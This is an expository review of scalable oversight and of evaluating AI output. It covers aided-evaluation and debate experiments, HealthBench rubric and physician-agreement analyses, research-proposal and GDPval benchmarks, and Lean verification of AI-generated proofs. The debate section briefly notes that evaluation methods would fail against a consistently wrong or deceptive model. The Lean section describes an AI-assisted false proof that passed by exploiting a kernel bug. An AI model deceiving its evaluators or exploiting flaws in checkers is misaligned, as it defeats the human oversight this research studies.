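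In their chat experiment, 192 people recruited online each answered four questions with help from GPT-3.5, spending about seven minutes per question. They could not use the internet. They knew that the model was usually but not always right. When the researchers had asked it the questions directly beforehand, it had answered exactly three of each person's four correctly. Half the participants first read arguments the researchers had generated for both answers, which were meant to stop them from settling on one side too early.

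Participants were right 55% of the time before talking to the model and 71% afterwards. They would have scored 75% by accepting the model's original answers. The group that read both arguments scored 73% and the other group 69%, but the difference was not statistically significant. The chance of a £6 bonus made no detectable difference either.

These results imply a false acceptance rate of 62.5%. Each of the 192 participants had one question that the model had answered wrongly, and 120 of them failed to reach the right answer. On the 576 questions that the model had answered correctly, the overall accuracy implies that participants agreed with it about 82% of the time. They could therefore tell wrong answers from right ones to some extent, so the outputs were not beyond human evaluation in the sense used here. But participants rejected more right answers (about 103) than they corrected wrong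 ones (72).

Whether that trade-off is worthwhile depends on the stakes. About 20% of the answers that participants accepted were wrong, compared with 25% of all the answers they reviewed. A developer who fears one bad approval more than several needless rejections might welcome even this modest improvement. But the trade-off gets worse as models improve. If people overruled a model that was right 96% of the time at the same rates, then for every thousand answers they would fix 15 of its 40 errors and overrule about 170 correct answers. People would probably defer more to such a model, so they would overrule fewer correct answers but also accept more wrong ones.

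The 72 rescues are also less impressive than they look. In 20, GPT-3.5 switched to supporting the right answer during the conversation. In another 40, participants got the model to contradict itself or worked out the answer by asking about it in different ways. These participants were evaluating the model's answers, but their methods relied on GPT-3.5 being inconsistent. Recchia and colleagues point out that such methods would fail against a model that was consistently wrong or skilled at deception.

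The one encouraging result was that, on questions the model had answered wrongly, participants who had read arguments for both sides were more accurate than those who hadn't. The researchers had not planned this comparison, so it needs to be replicated.

Their web-research experiment gave people much better conditions. Over several weeks, 106 freelancers worked on 48 questions each, for at least $840. For each question, they read GPT-4's answer and argument, then researched online for about 20 minutes. Half also received a list, written by GPT-4, of things to look up to check its answer. One question asked which of two Lojban sentences better translates "At the funeral, I could do nothing but cry." GPT-4 explained that one sentence used a word for crying and the other a word for screaming. Its list sensibly began with looking up both words.

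Participants with the list got 73% right, and those without it got 74%. GPT-4's answers were right 75% of the time, so participants would have done at least as well by accepting them as by spending 20 minutes researching each question. In the first of two waves of participants, the list seemed to do some harm. Experts who reviewed the lists thought only about 40% of the suggestions were likely to lead a non-expert in a useful direction.

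Research also made people more confident in GPT-4's answer, even when the answer was wrong. The effect persisted in the second wave, where participants earned $15 for each correct answer. Recchia and colleagues suspect confirmation bias, the tendency to favor evidence for what one already believes. An argument for a wrong conclusion usually contains many true statements, and someone who confirms them one by one may come to trust the conclusion more.

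Ten other people did the same research without seeing any AI output, and they also averaged 73%. Two of them got 90% and 88%, higher than any of the 106 participants in the main experiment, while another two got 50% and 58%. Ten people are too few to say whether hiding the AI's answer helps, but the spread suggests that a developer could gain more from finding the best evaluators than from giving average ones a list.

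Recchia and colleagues knew of no published test, with human judges and a modern frontier model, in which a method of aided evaluation worked better than simply having the model pick an answer and argue for it. Their own experiments don't rule out that a better method would, because they used 2023 models, two-option questions and two very simple kinds of help.

### Debate

Debate is the aid that researchers have studied most. Geoffrey Irving and colleagues at OpenAI proposed it in 2018. Two copies of a model argue for opposite answers, and a person or a weaker model decides which answer is right. Researchers hope that a lie is harder to defend than to expose, so that a judge who could not find the answer alone can still pick the honest side.

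In experiments before 2025, whether debate helped judges depended heavily on what they could see. In the successful experiments, judges answered questions about a story that only the debaters could read. The debaters could quote the story, and judges did better than with a consultant, a single model that argued for an assigned answer, which was wrong half the time. These experiments gave the debaters more information than the judge, but not necessarily more ability. In a 2024 study where debaters and judges saw the same material, debate did not consistently beat letting the judge answer directly. Judges agreed more often with more capable consultants, including when the consultants were wrong.

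*Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) reports the best recent result in debate's favor. Its five experiments involved 507 people in total and covered ten scientific and technical subjects that most people know little about. For example, someone who believes supersonic passenger aircraft never existed will probably also believe that US policy in the 1970s only encouraged exploratory research, when in fact it restricted an existing market. The researchers wrote a true and a false statement for each of 100 such points. Participants picked the statement they believed, read a debate between two copies of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5, and picked again. Each debater had three turns of up to 100 words, and neither knew what the participant believed.

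Before the debate, 41.3% of participants picked the true statement, and afterwards 57.6% did. With a consultant arguing for one statement, the figure fell from 51.3% to 48.8%. Combining several judges in a weighted vote produced the largest gain, from 45.8% to 65.3%. Debate therefore helped people correct false beliefs about subjects outside their expertise, in an experiment that hid no story from them and used a much stronger model than Recchia and colleagues had.

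The gain is statistically significant but not large. The percentages correspond to 38 of 92 people choosing the true statement before the debate and 53 after it, so more than four in ten still chose the false one. When Carro and colleagues asked about a related point instead of the one debated, accuracy rose from 50.6% to 58.4%, but chance could easily explain that difference.

The result also does not answer Recchia and colleagues' challenge. The debaters and the consultant argued for whichever side the researchers assigned them, and participants never learned which statement Claude Opus 4.5 would have chosen on its own. They might have done better if they had known. When Carro and colleagues used language models as judges, OpenAI's GPT-5.2 picked the true statement 84.8% of the time before reading any debate. A person who deferred to GPT-5.2 would have done much better than one who read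 a debate and decided alone.

Debate can still be useful. Deferring to the model works only as long as it is honest and usually right, and people want oversight because they can't be sure of that. A debate gives the judge some chance of catching a model that lies. An experiment with an honest model can't measure how much debate helps, because that depends on how bad the model is.

Using weaker models as judges would save human time, but debate helped them less reliably. GPT-5.2 improved from 84.8% to 90.4%, while Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 fell from 85.3% to 78.9%, though the fall was not quite statistically significant. In most settings, the model judges did not improve nearly as much as the human judges. A developer therefore can't assume that a method tested with human judges will also work with model judges.

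As of October 2026, Bodkin and colleagues had found no documented case of a leading AI company using such scalable oversight protocols in production.

### Questions that nobody can answer yet

In all of these experiments, somebody knew the answer. The specialists who wrote GPQA could solve their own questions, the contractors knew which bugs they had inserted, and legal and medical experts verified Recchia and colleagues' answers. None of the experiments can therefore show that AI output exceeds the best human evaluators' ability to judge it, because that would require questions that no person could answer.

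Researchers can partly get around this by asking experts who know only that an answer is wrong. A cardiologist may not know what disease a patient has but still be sure that it isn't heart disease. *Towards Scalable Oversight via Partitioned Human Supervision* (Yin, Ishida and Sugiyama, 2025) shows how to estimate a model's accuracy from such judgments. For each multiple-choice question, the researcher picks one option at random and asks a specialist in that option's field whether it is correct. If the specialist says no, the researcher checks whether the model chose that option.

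A model that is right never chooses an option that a specialist has correctly ruled out. A model that is wrong chooses one of the *K* − 1 wrong options, and has a 1 in *K* − 1 chance of landing on the one that the specialist happened to rule out. If *A* is the model's accuracy and *q* is how often it avoids the ruled-out option, then 1 − *q* = (1 − *A*)/(*K* − 1), which gives

*A* = (*K* − 1)*q* − (*K* − 2).

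With four options, a model that avoids the ruled-out option 95% of the time has an estimated accuracy of 3 × 0.95 − 2, or 85%. Judgments that only rule out an option carry less information than full answers, so at 85% accuracy a researcher needs about 3.4 times as many to get an equally precise estimate.

The method's estimate of a model's accuracy can also put a lower limit on how often evaluators accept wrong answers. Suppose reviewers approve 95% of a model's answers, and the method estimates that 85% are correct. Then 15 of every 100 answers are wrong, but the reviewers rejected only 5, so they must have approved at least 10 wrong ones. Their false acceptance rate is at least two thirds, even though nobody can say which approvals were mistaken.

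Yin and colleagues checked their estimates on benchmarks with known answers, so the method hasn't yet been shown to work when the answers are unknown, which is where it would matter most. It needs questions with a fixed list of options, each of which some specialist can reliably rule out if it is wrong. Medical diagnosis comes close to meeting these conditions. A research plan or a policy proposal usually doesn't, because it has no short list of alternatives and specialists may disagree about whether it is wrong.

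## Expert opinion where no answer key exists

Most professional work, such as replying to a worried patient or planning research, has neither a final score nor an answer key. Researchers can still measure how often several experts agree about the same output, and whether experts who try to improve it succeed. Both methods compare people's opinions with each other, so neither can produce a false acceptance rate.

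### Physicians editing a model's answers

OpenAI released HealthBench, a test of how well models handle medical conversations, in May 2025. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI says its latest models outperform doctors in medical benchmark*, OpenAI worked with 262 physicians from 60 countries to create 5,000 conversations in 26 specialties. Each conversation comes with a rubric, a list of criteria for what a good answer should or should not contain. Each criterion is worth between −10 and +10 points, and an answer's score is its total as a share of the maximum. The physicians set the criteria in advance, and OpenAI's GPT-4.1 decides whether an answer meets each one.

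OpenAI also asked physicians to write answers and scored the answers in the same way. Physicians who worked without AI got the lowest scores. Physicians who edited answers from OpenAI's September 2024 models improved them, but those who started from answers by the April 2025 models, o3 and GPT-4.1, did not.

o3's answers still had flaws for the physicians to find. They scored only 0.60, missing 40% of the points that other physicians had thought worth awarding. OpenAI later reported 67.2% for GPT-5, so better answers by the same standard were possible. The editing physicians either did not see how to produce them or spent their effort on things the rubrics did not reward. OpenAI also concedes that physicians don't normally write chat-style answers, so a physician could be a good judge of medical advice without being good at writing it for a chatbot.

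### Errors that the rubrics miss

In *When Rubrics Fail*, Farrow, Li and colleagues (2026) tested whether rubrics detect planted errors. They had another model insert a single error into each of a set of answers written by o3, then scored both versions with the benchmark's own rubric and grader. In the paper's opening example, an answer with a hundredfold dosing error scores the same as the safe version.

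Such ties were the most common outcome. If a win for the original answer counts as 1 and a tie as ½, the average over all pairs would be 1 for a perfect rubric and 0.5 for a useless one. HealthBench scored 0.599. Twelve clinical reviewers examined 117 of the pairs, and in 80% of their reviews they said the error could change the patient's diagnosis or treatment. They agreed strongly about wrong doses and numerical cut-offs, which were among the errors the rubrics detected least often.

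Rubric writers can list the advice they expect to matter, but not every wrong number a model might produce. A physician who corrected a wrong dose in one of o3's answers would often have gained no points for it. Some of the physicians' edits may therefore have made the answers safer without raising the scores.

Farrow and colleagues also tried splitting each answer into separate claims and searching the web for evidence on each. On 380 pairs with tied scores, this method flagged about 78% of the planted errors, but it also flagged claims in 55% of the original answers. Nobody checked whether the latter flags were false alarms or real mistakes by o3, so an evaluator using this method would still have to judge the flags.

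### A test built by the company that took it

OpenAI commissioned the rubrics, chose GPT-4.1 as the grader, and then reported that its own models had beaten the physicians. GPT-4.1 also graded its own answers. But the data and code are public, and others have rerun parts of the test. *Does the Citation Matter?* (2026) repeated OpenAI's comparison of GPT-4.1's grades with physicians' on 3,000 cases and got an agreement score of 0.707, close to OpenAI's 0.709. This makes a reporting error unlikely, but it doesn't rule out that the rubrics favor the kind of answer OpenAI's models tend to write.

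*GAPS* (2025) argues that HealthBench neither justifies how it weights its criteria nor links them to medical evidence. For the newer professional version of the test, *Medical AI Neglects Real Treatment Outcomes* (2026) found support in authoritative guidelines for 881 of the 985 clinical criteria (89%), while guidelines contradicted 28. Yet *Are We Grading Properly?* (2026) flagged 65% of the criteria in the same version as rigid or badly matched to what they were meant to measure. Both findings can be right, because a medically correct criterion can still penalize a good answer that makes the point differently. Language models did most of the classifying in both analyses, so neither percentage is very reliable.

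OpenAI released the professional version, HealthBench Professional, in April 2026. It covers clinicians' own uses of AI, such as consultations, documentation and medical research. OpenMFM's *HealthBench Professional* (2026), an outside review, notes that at least three physicians adjudicated every example. The physicians who wrote the comparison answers had unlimited time and web access, so haste can't explain their scores. The Decoder's *OpenAI says its new ChatGPT for Clinicians outperforms doctors on clinical tasks* gives the results on a scale of 0 to 100:

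| Source of the answers | Score |
|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 in ChatGPT for Clinicians | 59.0 |
| GPT-5.4 alone | 48.1 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 47.0 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 43.8 |
| Physicians | 43.7 |
| Grok 4.2 | 36.1 |

A model from Anthropic also beat the physicians and one from Google matched them, so an advantage for OpenAI's own models can't fully explain the result. But the professional version has only about two criteria per question, compared with eleven in the original, and Farrow and colleagues found that sound answers and answers with planted errors received nearly the same scores. A 15-point lead is therefore weak evidence about how often the answers contain a dangerous mistake.

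Before launching ChatGPT for Clinicians, OpenAI had physicians try it in 6,924 conversations, and they rated 99.6% of the responses safe and accurate. Without an independent check, that figure can't show how many of the approved responses were wrong.

### How often physicians disagree

To test the grader, OpenAI had collected 60,896 verdicts from physicians on whether particular answers met particular criteria. The verdicts cover 29,511 cases, 94% of which had exactly two graders. *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench* (Borgohain and Mariathas, 2026) found that the physicians split in 22.5% of cases. That is worse than it sounds, because the physicians said "met" 77% of the time, and two people saying "met" at random at that rate would split only 35% of the time.

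These splits limit the score that any grader can get. When two physicians disagree, every possible verdict matches one of them and contradicts the other. If every case had two graders, then even a grader that matched all the unanimous verdicts would agree with only

77.5% + ½ × 22.5% ≈ 89%

of the physicians' grades. A grader that was always right could do no better, and it would do worse wherever both physicians were wrong.

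OpenAI also reports a stricter measure, macro F1. It scores the grader separately on "met" and "not met" and averages the two, so a grader can't do well by always saying "met". On the same assumption of two graders per case, the ceiling on this measure is about 0.86, and one physician judged against another would score about 0.68. GPT-4.1's 0.709 is therefore roughly what a physician would get. Borgohain and Mariathas suggest that disagreement among physicians explains the 0.709 more than any weakness of the model does. That is right if physicians are the comparison, but a better grader could score well above 0.709.

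Differences between physicians accounted for only 2.4% of the variation in verdicts, so a few unusually harsh or lenient physicians don't explain the splits. Differences between criteria accounted for 15.8%. The remaining 82% came from the particular combination of physician, answer and criterion, or from chance.

A separate group of physicians had labeled some of the conversations by the kind of uncertainty they contained. Where information was missing or the wording was unclear, graders split in 28.0% of cases. Where the medical question itself was unsettled, they split in 13.4%, almost the same as the 13.2% for conversations with no uncertainty. If disagreement were a sign that a question has no right answer, we would expect a larger gap. The gap may be small because physicians readily agree on whether an answer admits that the evidence is unsettled. However, the labels explain only about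 3% of the variation in disagreement.

Some of the disagreement may come from individual physicians being inconsistent, but no physician graded the same case twice, so the data can't show whether this is so. Borgohain and Mariathas cite an earlier study of breast biopsies in which pathologists who re-examined samples from a borderline category repeated their own diagnosis only 53% of the time.

### Choosing between research proposals

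Unlike medical advice, a proposal for AI safety research has no guidelines to judge it by, and finding out whether the idea was good may take months of work. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) tested whether models can choose between such proposals the way experienced researchers do. That ability would matter if AI took over much of this research.

Baig and colleagues had Claude Opus 4.6 write 135 proposals, three for each of 45 questions. One question was what research would help with defenses that score well on benchmarks but fail against new kinds of attack in real use. Ten safety researchers, with between six months and four years of experience, gave the proposals overall scores from 1 to 5 and stated how confident they were. Four researchers worked on each question, first alone and then in two pairs, where they discussed their disagreements and revised their scores. Baig and colleagues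 then checked how often a researcher's preference between two proposals matched the preferences of the other pair, who had taken no part in that researcher's discussion.

| Preferences between proposals for the same question | Agreement with the other pair |
|---|---|
| All, before discussion | 53% |
| All, after discussion | 49% |
| Strong confidence, before discussion | 59% |
| Strong confidence, after discussion | 68% |
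| Strong confidence, after discussion, scores at least 2 points apart | 83% |

Chance would give 50%. Discussion alone did not help, and strong confidence without discussion did not clearly help. The two together did, perhaps because talking to a colleague taught researchers which of their opinions deserved confidence. The 68% figure is based on only 65 comparisons, and the 83% on fewer than 20.

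To get enough pairs for a benchmark, Baig and colleagues also compared proposals written for different questions. They kept pairs in which one researcher, after discussion, was strongly confident and had scored the proposals at least 2 points apart, and they used each proposal in at most ten pairs. This left 92 pairs, each with that researcher's preference as the correct answer.

Often no single outside researcher had scored both proposals in a pair, so Baig and colleagues drew a score for each proposal from someone outside the original discussion and checked which proposal scored higher. This gave the estimate of 77% human agreement. They think it is slightly too low, because researchers use the 1-to-5 scale differently. On the 50 pairs where another researcher had scored both proposals, agreement was 83%. But they had to drop some pairs to stay within the limit of ten per proposal, and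 dropping different ones at random gave estimates from 70% to 82%. Two of the ten researchers supplied 65 of the 92 answers.

The 77% therefore applies to pairs that Baig and colleagues selected because one researcher had a strong and considered preference. Across the proposals as a whole, experienced researchers agreed about as often as they would by chance.

The best model, Anthropic's Fable 5, chose the researchers' preferred proposal in 60% of pairs. That is barely above chance, because with so few pairs the margin of error is about 10 points either way. Two models released later, Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, scored 51% and 48%.

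Commenters on the LessWrong post about *TASTE* objected that the researchers, unlike the models, had discussed their judgments. One commenter also calculated that researchers had spent only about ten minutes on each proposal, too little for a considered opinion. A co-author of the benchmark replied that it might be fairer to say that models do worse than "pairs of researchers, after a discussion stage".

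### Better judgment can score worse

A benchmark that uses experts' preferences as its answer key penalizes a model for being right where the experts are wrong, as does the test in Manheim's medical AI example. Suppose that one proposal in each of 100 pairs really is better, and that the expert who supplies the answers picks it in 80 of them. A flawless judge agrees with the expert on only those 80 pairs, so it scores 80%. A second expert is also right on 80 pairs and shares 15 of the first expert's 20 mistakes. The two experts agree on 75 pairs where both are right and 15 where both are wrong, so the second expert scores 90%, ten points higher than the flawless judge. A model that copied the first expert exactly would score 100%.

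Experts agree partly because they know the same things and partly because they make the same mistakes. Without an answer key, the agreement rate can't show how much of the agreement comes from each.

This problem probably doesn't explain the low scores on TASTE. A flawless judge would score 50% only if the researchers' choices were right half the time, in which case the benchmark would measure nothing. The models also failed a check that needs no answer key. Reversing the order of two proposals changed some models' stated probabilities by up to 25 percentage points, although order doesn't affect which proposal is better. Models that were more sensitive to order tended to agree less with the researchers.

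Part of the gap comes from a difference in standards. Fable 5 agreed with the researchers on 69% of the 74 pairs in which the proposals answered different questions. Its overall score was 60%, so it agreed with them on only about 4 of the other 18 pairs, in which both proposals answered the same question. The researchers and the models were both told not to focus on how well a proposal answered the question. The models often judged by that anyway, much as commentators judged AlphaGo's moves by territory instead of the test that counted. When Baig and colleagues hid the question, the models' accuracy on the 18 same-question pairs rose by 17 percentage points.

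Comparing AI proposals with what scientists went on to do doesn't remove the problem. *IdeaScientist* (Liu, Tao and colleagues, 2026) trains a system to propose research by comparing its proposal for a problem with the method that a later human paper used. The comparison excludes the paper's experimental results, so the system earns credit for matching the human method however well it worked, and can lose credit for proposing a better one.

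### Professionals comparing finished work

*GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025) uses expert preference to evaluate ordinary office work. Its tasks come from 44 occupations and were written by people with an average of 14 years' experience. A task takes a professional about seven hours on average and results in a document, spreadsheet, presentation or similar product. As Epoch AI explains, an expert in the field sees the task and two unlabeled pieces of work, one by a model and one by a human professional, and ranks them.

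In the original *GDPval* results, graders rated Claude Opus 4.1's work as good as or better than the professional's in 47.6% of comparisons. That model is now more than a year old, so the results are more useful as evidence about the graders. According to *Automated Grader Agreement Ceiling*, a set of reading notes on the paper, human graders agreed with each other 71% of the time, and an automated grader agreed with them 66% of the time. Agreement was highest for the weaker models, whose work was easier to tell from a person's.

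Graders considered style and layout as well as correctness. The Decoder's *OpenAI says top AI models are reaching expert territory* (2025) reports that Claude Opus 4.1 won 48% of comparisons when the product was a slide presentation but only 14% when it was plain text. The tasks behind the two figures differ, so this doesn't prove that graders preferred the slides for their appearance. But a grader's preference between two products can't show whether the grader checked the numbers in them.

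Agreement could fall toward chance as models improve for two very different reasons. The model's work and the professional's may have become equally good, so that graders are choosing by taste, or one may contain a serious flaw that the graders can't see.

### What disagreement can mean

The same ambiguity affects every result in which experts disagree. The output may be beyond human evaluation, or the question may not have one right answer. Even high agreement doesn't show that experts can evaluate the output, because they may all be persuaded by the same error.

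Why experts disagree is more informative than how often they do. Baig and colleagues recorded the researchers' discussions and used a language model to sort the disagreements by cause. In 17% of cases one researcher had misread the proposal, in 6% both found the text confusing, and in 9% one didn't know about relevant earlier work. More time or knowledge would fix these. Another 23% came from different expectations about facts, such as how well a technique would carry over to new situations. These have a right answer, but nobody will know it until someone runs the experiment. In 21%, the researchers weighed importance, novelty and practicality differently, and there may be no right answer.

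Further tests could separate these causes. If experts contradict their own earlier verdicts when they see the same output again, some of the disagreement is noise. If the disagreement shrinks when they get the missing facts or more time, the original conditions caused part of it. Planted-error tests would help too, but somebody still has to decide which flaws matter. When Farrow and colleagues asked pairs of clinicians whether a planted error could change a patient's diagnosis or treatment, the two agreed only 69% of the time.

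## Proofs that few people have read

A computer can verify every step of a proof written in a strict enough language, no matter how long the proof is or who wrote it. Doctors and research planners can't check their arguments this way. In 2026 AI systems produced new mathematics faster than people could read it, so mathematics is the best place to see what happens when a mechanical check replaces human evaluation.

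### Earlier proofs that strained referees

Long proofs gave referees trouble well before AI wrote any. In 1976, Kenneth Appel and Wolfgang Haken proved the four-color theorem, which states that four colors are enough to color any flat map so that neighboring regions differ. They reduced the problem to a long list of cases for a computer to check. Asterisk's *Automating Math* puts the computing time at over a thousand hours, and no referee could repeat that work by hand.

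According to the Kepler conjecture, no arrangement of equal balls fills more than π/√18 of space, or about 74%. Thomas Hales announced a proof in 1998 that relied on long computer calculations. Referees spent years on it and reported that they were 99% certain it was right but could not certify the calculations. Hales then led a project to rewrite the proof so that a program could verify all of it. The rewrite took about 20 work-years and ran to 500,000 lines, according to Hales's *What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover* (2026).

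AI now does this kind of rewriting much faster. In September 2026 Anthropic announced that AI had formalized a proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, producing 13 million lines in 11 days. Nobody will read them all, so people's confidence in them has to come from the program that checks them.

### How a proof checker works

Lean is the most popular proof checker among mathematicians. A person or an AI system supplies definitions, the statement of a theorem and a proof. Many of the definitions come from mathlib, a shared, human-reviewed library that holds nearly 300,000 theorems. Lean expands the proof into elementary steps, and a small core program, the kernel, checks that each step follows from the axioms, the definitions and earlier steps.

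The lecture notes *Lean* (Freer and Subramanian, 2026) describe this design as a small trusted kernel that checks untrusted proofs. It doesn't matter how the author found the proof. An AI system can make a thousand bad guesses, because the kernel rejects every attempt with a gap. Persuasive writing, which misled the evaluators in Wen and colleagues' experiment, has no effect on the kernel.

*Lower Bound of 22 for 3x3 Matrix Multiplication over the Integers* (2026) lists what a person who audits its Lean proof has to do:

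1. Read the definitions and the statements of the theorems.
2. Compile the project, which makes the kernel check every proof.
3. Have Lean list the axioms behind each theorem, and confirm that only its three standard ones appear. (An unfinished proof shows up here, because Lean counts a missing step as an extra axiom.)
4. Run the proofs through a second, independent kernel.

Only the first step requires judgment about mathematics. The Lean Language Reference's *Validating a Lean Proof* likewise separates whether a theorem has a valid proof from what its statement means. It also classes unreviewed AI-generated proofs as potentially malicious and recommends checking them with a tool called comparator. The auditor writes the statement, and the tool checks that the submitted proof proves exactly that statement.

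A kernel is itself a program and can have bugs. In July 2026 Lean accepted an AI-assisted "disproof" of the Collatz conjecture, a well-known problem about sequences of whole numbers. Lean's creator explains in *Postmortem for Kernel Soundness Bug #14576* (de Moura, 2026) that the proof exploited a missing check in the kernel. It also passed a week-old version of a second kernel because of an unrelated bug, which that kernel's developers had already fixed. Lean's developers released a fix an hour after receiving the report. *Lean Now Ships with Verified Kernels* (de Moura, 2026) reports that by October Lean came with four additional kernels, one of which has a machine-checked proof of consistency. A false proof would now have to exploit flaws in several separately written programs, so people have good reason to treat a proof that passes all of them as correct.

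### Proving a statement that nobody meant

The mathematician Kevin Buzzard gives a small example of a misstated theorem on the blog Xena, in Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026). According to Fermat's Last Theorem, no positive whole numbers *a*, *b* and *c* satisfy *a*ⁿ + *b*ⁿ = *c*ⁿ when *n* is 3 or more. A natural way to write this in Lean is

for all natural numbers *a*, *b*, *c* and *n* with *n* ≥ 3, *a*ⁿ + *b*ⁿ ≠ *c*ⁿ.

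In Lean, however, the natural numbers include 0, and 0³ + 0³ = 0³, so the Lean version is false. The kernel would accept a short proof of its negation. Someone who heard only that Lean had verified a disproof of Fermat's Last Theorem would be misled, even though the kernel had worked correctly.

An expert would spot the zero at once. Kallel and El Louadi (2026), in *Verification abundance, adjudication scarcity*, describe a subtler slip in Hales's project on the Kepler conjecture. The intended theorem was that, within a ball of radius *r*, the density of any packing is at most

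π/√18 + *c*/*r*,

where a single constant *c* works for every packing. Hales's version let *c* depend on the packing. The two versions differ only in the order of "there is a constant" and "for every packing", and checking the proof doesn't reveal the difference. The slip did no harm to the famous conclusion, because *c*/*r* shrinks to zero for any given packing as *r* grows, which still leaves the 74% limit over all of space. But it takes a person who understands the geometry to see that.

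Kallel and El Louadi argue that no program can prove that a formal statement matches the intended one. The program would need a formal version of the intended statement to compare it with, and someone would then have to ask whether that version was faithful. The process ends only when somebody judges that a formal statement means what mathematicians intended.

This is a good argument that the last step can't be a formal proof. It doesn't show that a person must take that step, which is what Kallel and El Louadi conclude, because a language model can also compare a paper with a Lean file and give an opinion. But anyone who relies on that opinion is again accepting an AI output without a mechanical check.

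The amount people have to read varies widely. *Formalizing Carleson's Theorem in Lean* (2026) collects everything needed to understand its main theorems in 170 lines, less than 1% of the project. Buzzard describes a formal statement of the Hodge conjecture that relies on over 10,000 lines beyond mathlib.

Buzzard also discusses the company Axiom's verified proof of the classification of finite simple groups, a list of the building blocks of all finite groups. About 5,600 lines of AI-written definitions determine what the theorem means, and Buzzard had met nobody who claimed to have checked them carefully. He thinks the best evidence that the theorem is stated correctly is that Axiom's system proved it. This is reasonable here because if one group on the list had the wrong definition, the real group would probably be missing and the theorem would be false. But the system could still prove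 the theorem if a definition were loose enough to cover any group.

A valid Lean proof also doesn't guarantee that the written proof published with it is right. Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026), in *Navier–Stokes Lost in Translation*, compared the Lean and written versions of an OpenAI proof about the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids flow. OpenAI's theorem is that solutions can blow up when an outside force acts on the fluid. They conclude that the Lean proof doesn't correspond to the written one. The theorem stands because Lean's kernel checked a proof of it, but a mathematician who reads the paper is reading a different argument.

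### Checking the AI results of 2026

Some of the year's AI results took minutes to check. According to the Jacobian conjecture, a map defined by polynomials has a polynomial inverse whenever a quantity called its Jacobian determinant is a constant other than zero. By July 2026 a counterexample found with Anthropic's Fable model had disproved this in three or more dimensions. The counterexample was hard to find, but the mathematician Terence Tao noted in *A digestion of the Jacobian conjecture counterexample* that it was extremely quick to verify. A reader can compute the determinant and confirm that the map sends two different points to the same place, which no map with an inverse can do.

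OpenAI's disproof of the unit distance conjecture in May needed readers with more expertise. In 1946 Paul Erdős asked how many pairs among *n* points in a plane can lie exactly one unit apart. Mathematicians expected grids of points to be close to the best arrangement, but an OpenAI model found arrangements that beat them by a factor that grows as a power of *n*. As Kallel and El Louadi recount, on the day of the announcement five mathematicians, including Timothy Gowers, published a shorter version that they had verified themselves. They also traced its main ideas to earlier work.

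In August OpenAI published ten more results, described in *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science*, along with Lean proofs of all the main theorems. Kallel and El Louadi found that the checked proofs took up 20.6 MB and the statements that people needed to audit took up 55.6 KB, a ratio of 379 to 1. The file for a result about Connes's rigidity conjecture, which concerns whether an algebra built from a group determines the group, has only 223 lines.

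Those few lines are still hard to audit, because the statement files contain 218 purpose-built definitions and an auditor has to compare each with its standard meaning. For a theorem about the difficulty of a computational problem, for instance, OpenAI's model wrote its own definitions of a computer and of the complexity class NP. Some new definitions were probably unavoidable, because mathlib doesn't cover everything yet, but unnecessary ones are a known weakness of AI-written Lean code. *Sorries Are Not the Hard Part* (2026), an expert review of one largely automated formalization, found that the formalization's definitions were its weakest part and that many were unnecessary.

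OpenAI's records list the August project as "agent-reviewed", which suggests that another AI system had checked the statements. Kallel and El Louadi note that a person may still have read them. When a critic claimed that the Connes result was wrong, OpenAI and others disputed the critique, and some people asked language models who was right. Four weeks later, Kallel and El Louadi found no public sign that a qualified specialist had read the 223 lines and explained what they meant.

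Sienicki and Sienicki (2026), in *A Human Audit of OpenAI's AI-Generated Mathematical Proofs*, report that another researcher, also using AI, later found a separate counterexample, so Connes's conjecture is false. They also reviewed 18 assessments of the ten results and found no confirmed substantive error in any main theorem.

The assessments varied in depth. One reviewer thought that parts of a written proof were too compressed to verify fully, although Lean had checked its formal counterpart. An early audit reported an error in another proof, but the auditors withdrew the objection. It was plausible but applied to a formula that wasn't in the paper, because software had dropped a bar over a symbol while extracting text from the PDF, which turned a probability of failure into a probability of success.

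On October 6 OpenAI released 722 manuscripts with full or partial solutions to 372 open problems. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) reports that the model attempted about 4,000 problems and that each result took about three hours of ordinary ChatGPT Pro computing. OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts within a day (Retraction Watch, *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts*, 2026). Buzzard attributes the withdrawals to a sign error and notes that none of the three papers had Lean code. Leech and colleagues say 14 other proofs needed repairs, which they consider normal for new mathematics.

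Buzzard estimates that about 45% of the papers came with some Lean code. That leaves roughly 400, across 17 branches of mathematics, that someone would have to read in full. For about 38 of the 290 theorems that came with code, the code doesn't even state the paper's main theorem. One manuscript proves Lech's multiplicity conjecture, open since 1960, but its code covers only a corollary. OpenAI had not claimed otherwise, but a reader could easily assume that Lean had checked the main result of any paper that came with Lean code.

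Five mathematicians could work through one proof in May, but the field can't do that 722 times in a few months. Kallel and El Louadi point out that AI makes results easier to produce but doesn't give specialists more time to check them. In November, Buzzard wrote that people hadn't yet done all the basic checks on many of the October papers with Lean code, though he had no reason to expect failures.

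### Whether an unread proof counts as knowledge

In 1979 Richard DeMillo, Richard Lipton and Alan Perlis argued that mathematicians come to trust a theorem by reading, criticizing, simplifying and reusing its proof. They thought long mechanical verifications could not earn that trust because nobody would read them. In *The Industrialization of Noise*, DeMillo and Lipton (2026) apply this argument to OpenAI's October release and call the release pollution. They doubt that the formal statements are right and distrust the kernels. They attribute the false Collatz proof to a blind spot shared by the two kernels, but de Moura reports two unrelated bugs.

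DeMillo and Lipton's deeper objection would hold even if the statements and kernels were perfect. Someone who learns only that an unreadable proof passed a checker gains one bit of information. They don't learn why the theorem is true or gain a technique to use on another problem. Hundreds of such proofs may also distract mathematicians from work that would teach them more. DeMillo and Lipton therefore challenge AI developers to pick one result, submit it to a meeting of the American Mathematical Society and send someone who can explain it and answer questions.

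One reply is that correctness and understanding are both valuable, and a proof can provide one without the other. Hales values mathematics for its consistency and its reliability in support of science, neither of which requires every user to understand every proof. Mathematicians already rely on theorems whose proofs they haven't read. Few who cite the classification of finite simple groups, for example, have read its original proof, which fills thousands of pages. Kallel and El Louadi agree with DeMillo and Lipton that an unread proof doesn't produce belief the way reading one does, but they reject the conclusion that mechanical checking is futile.

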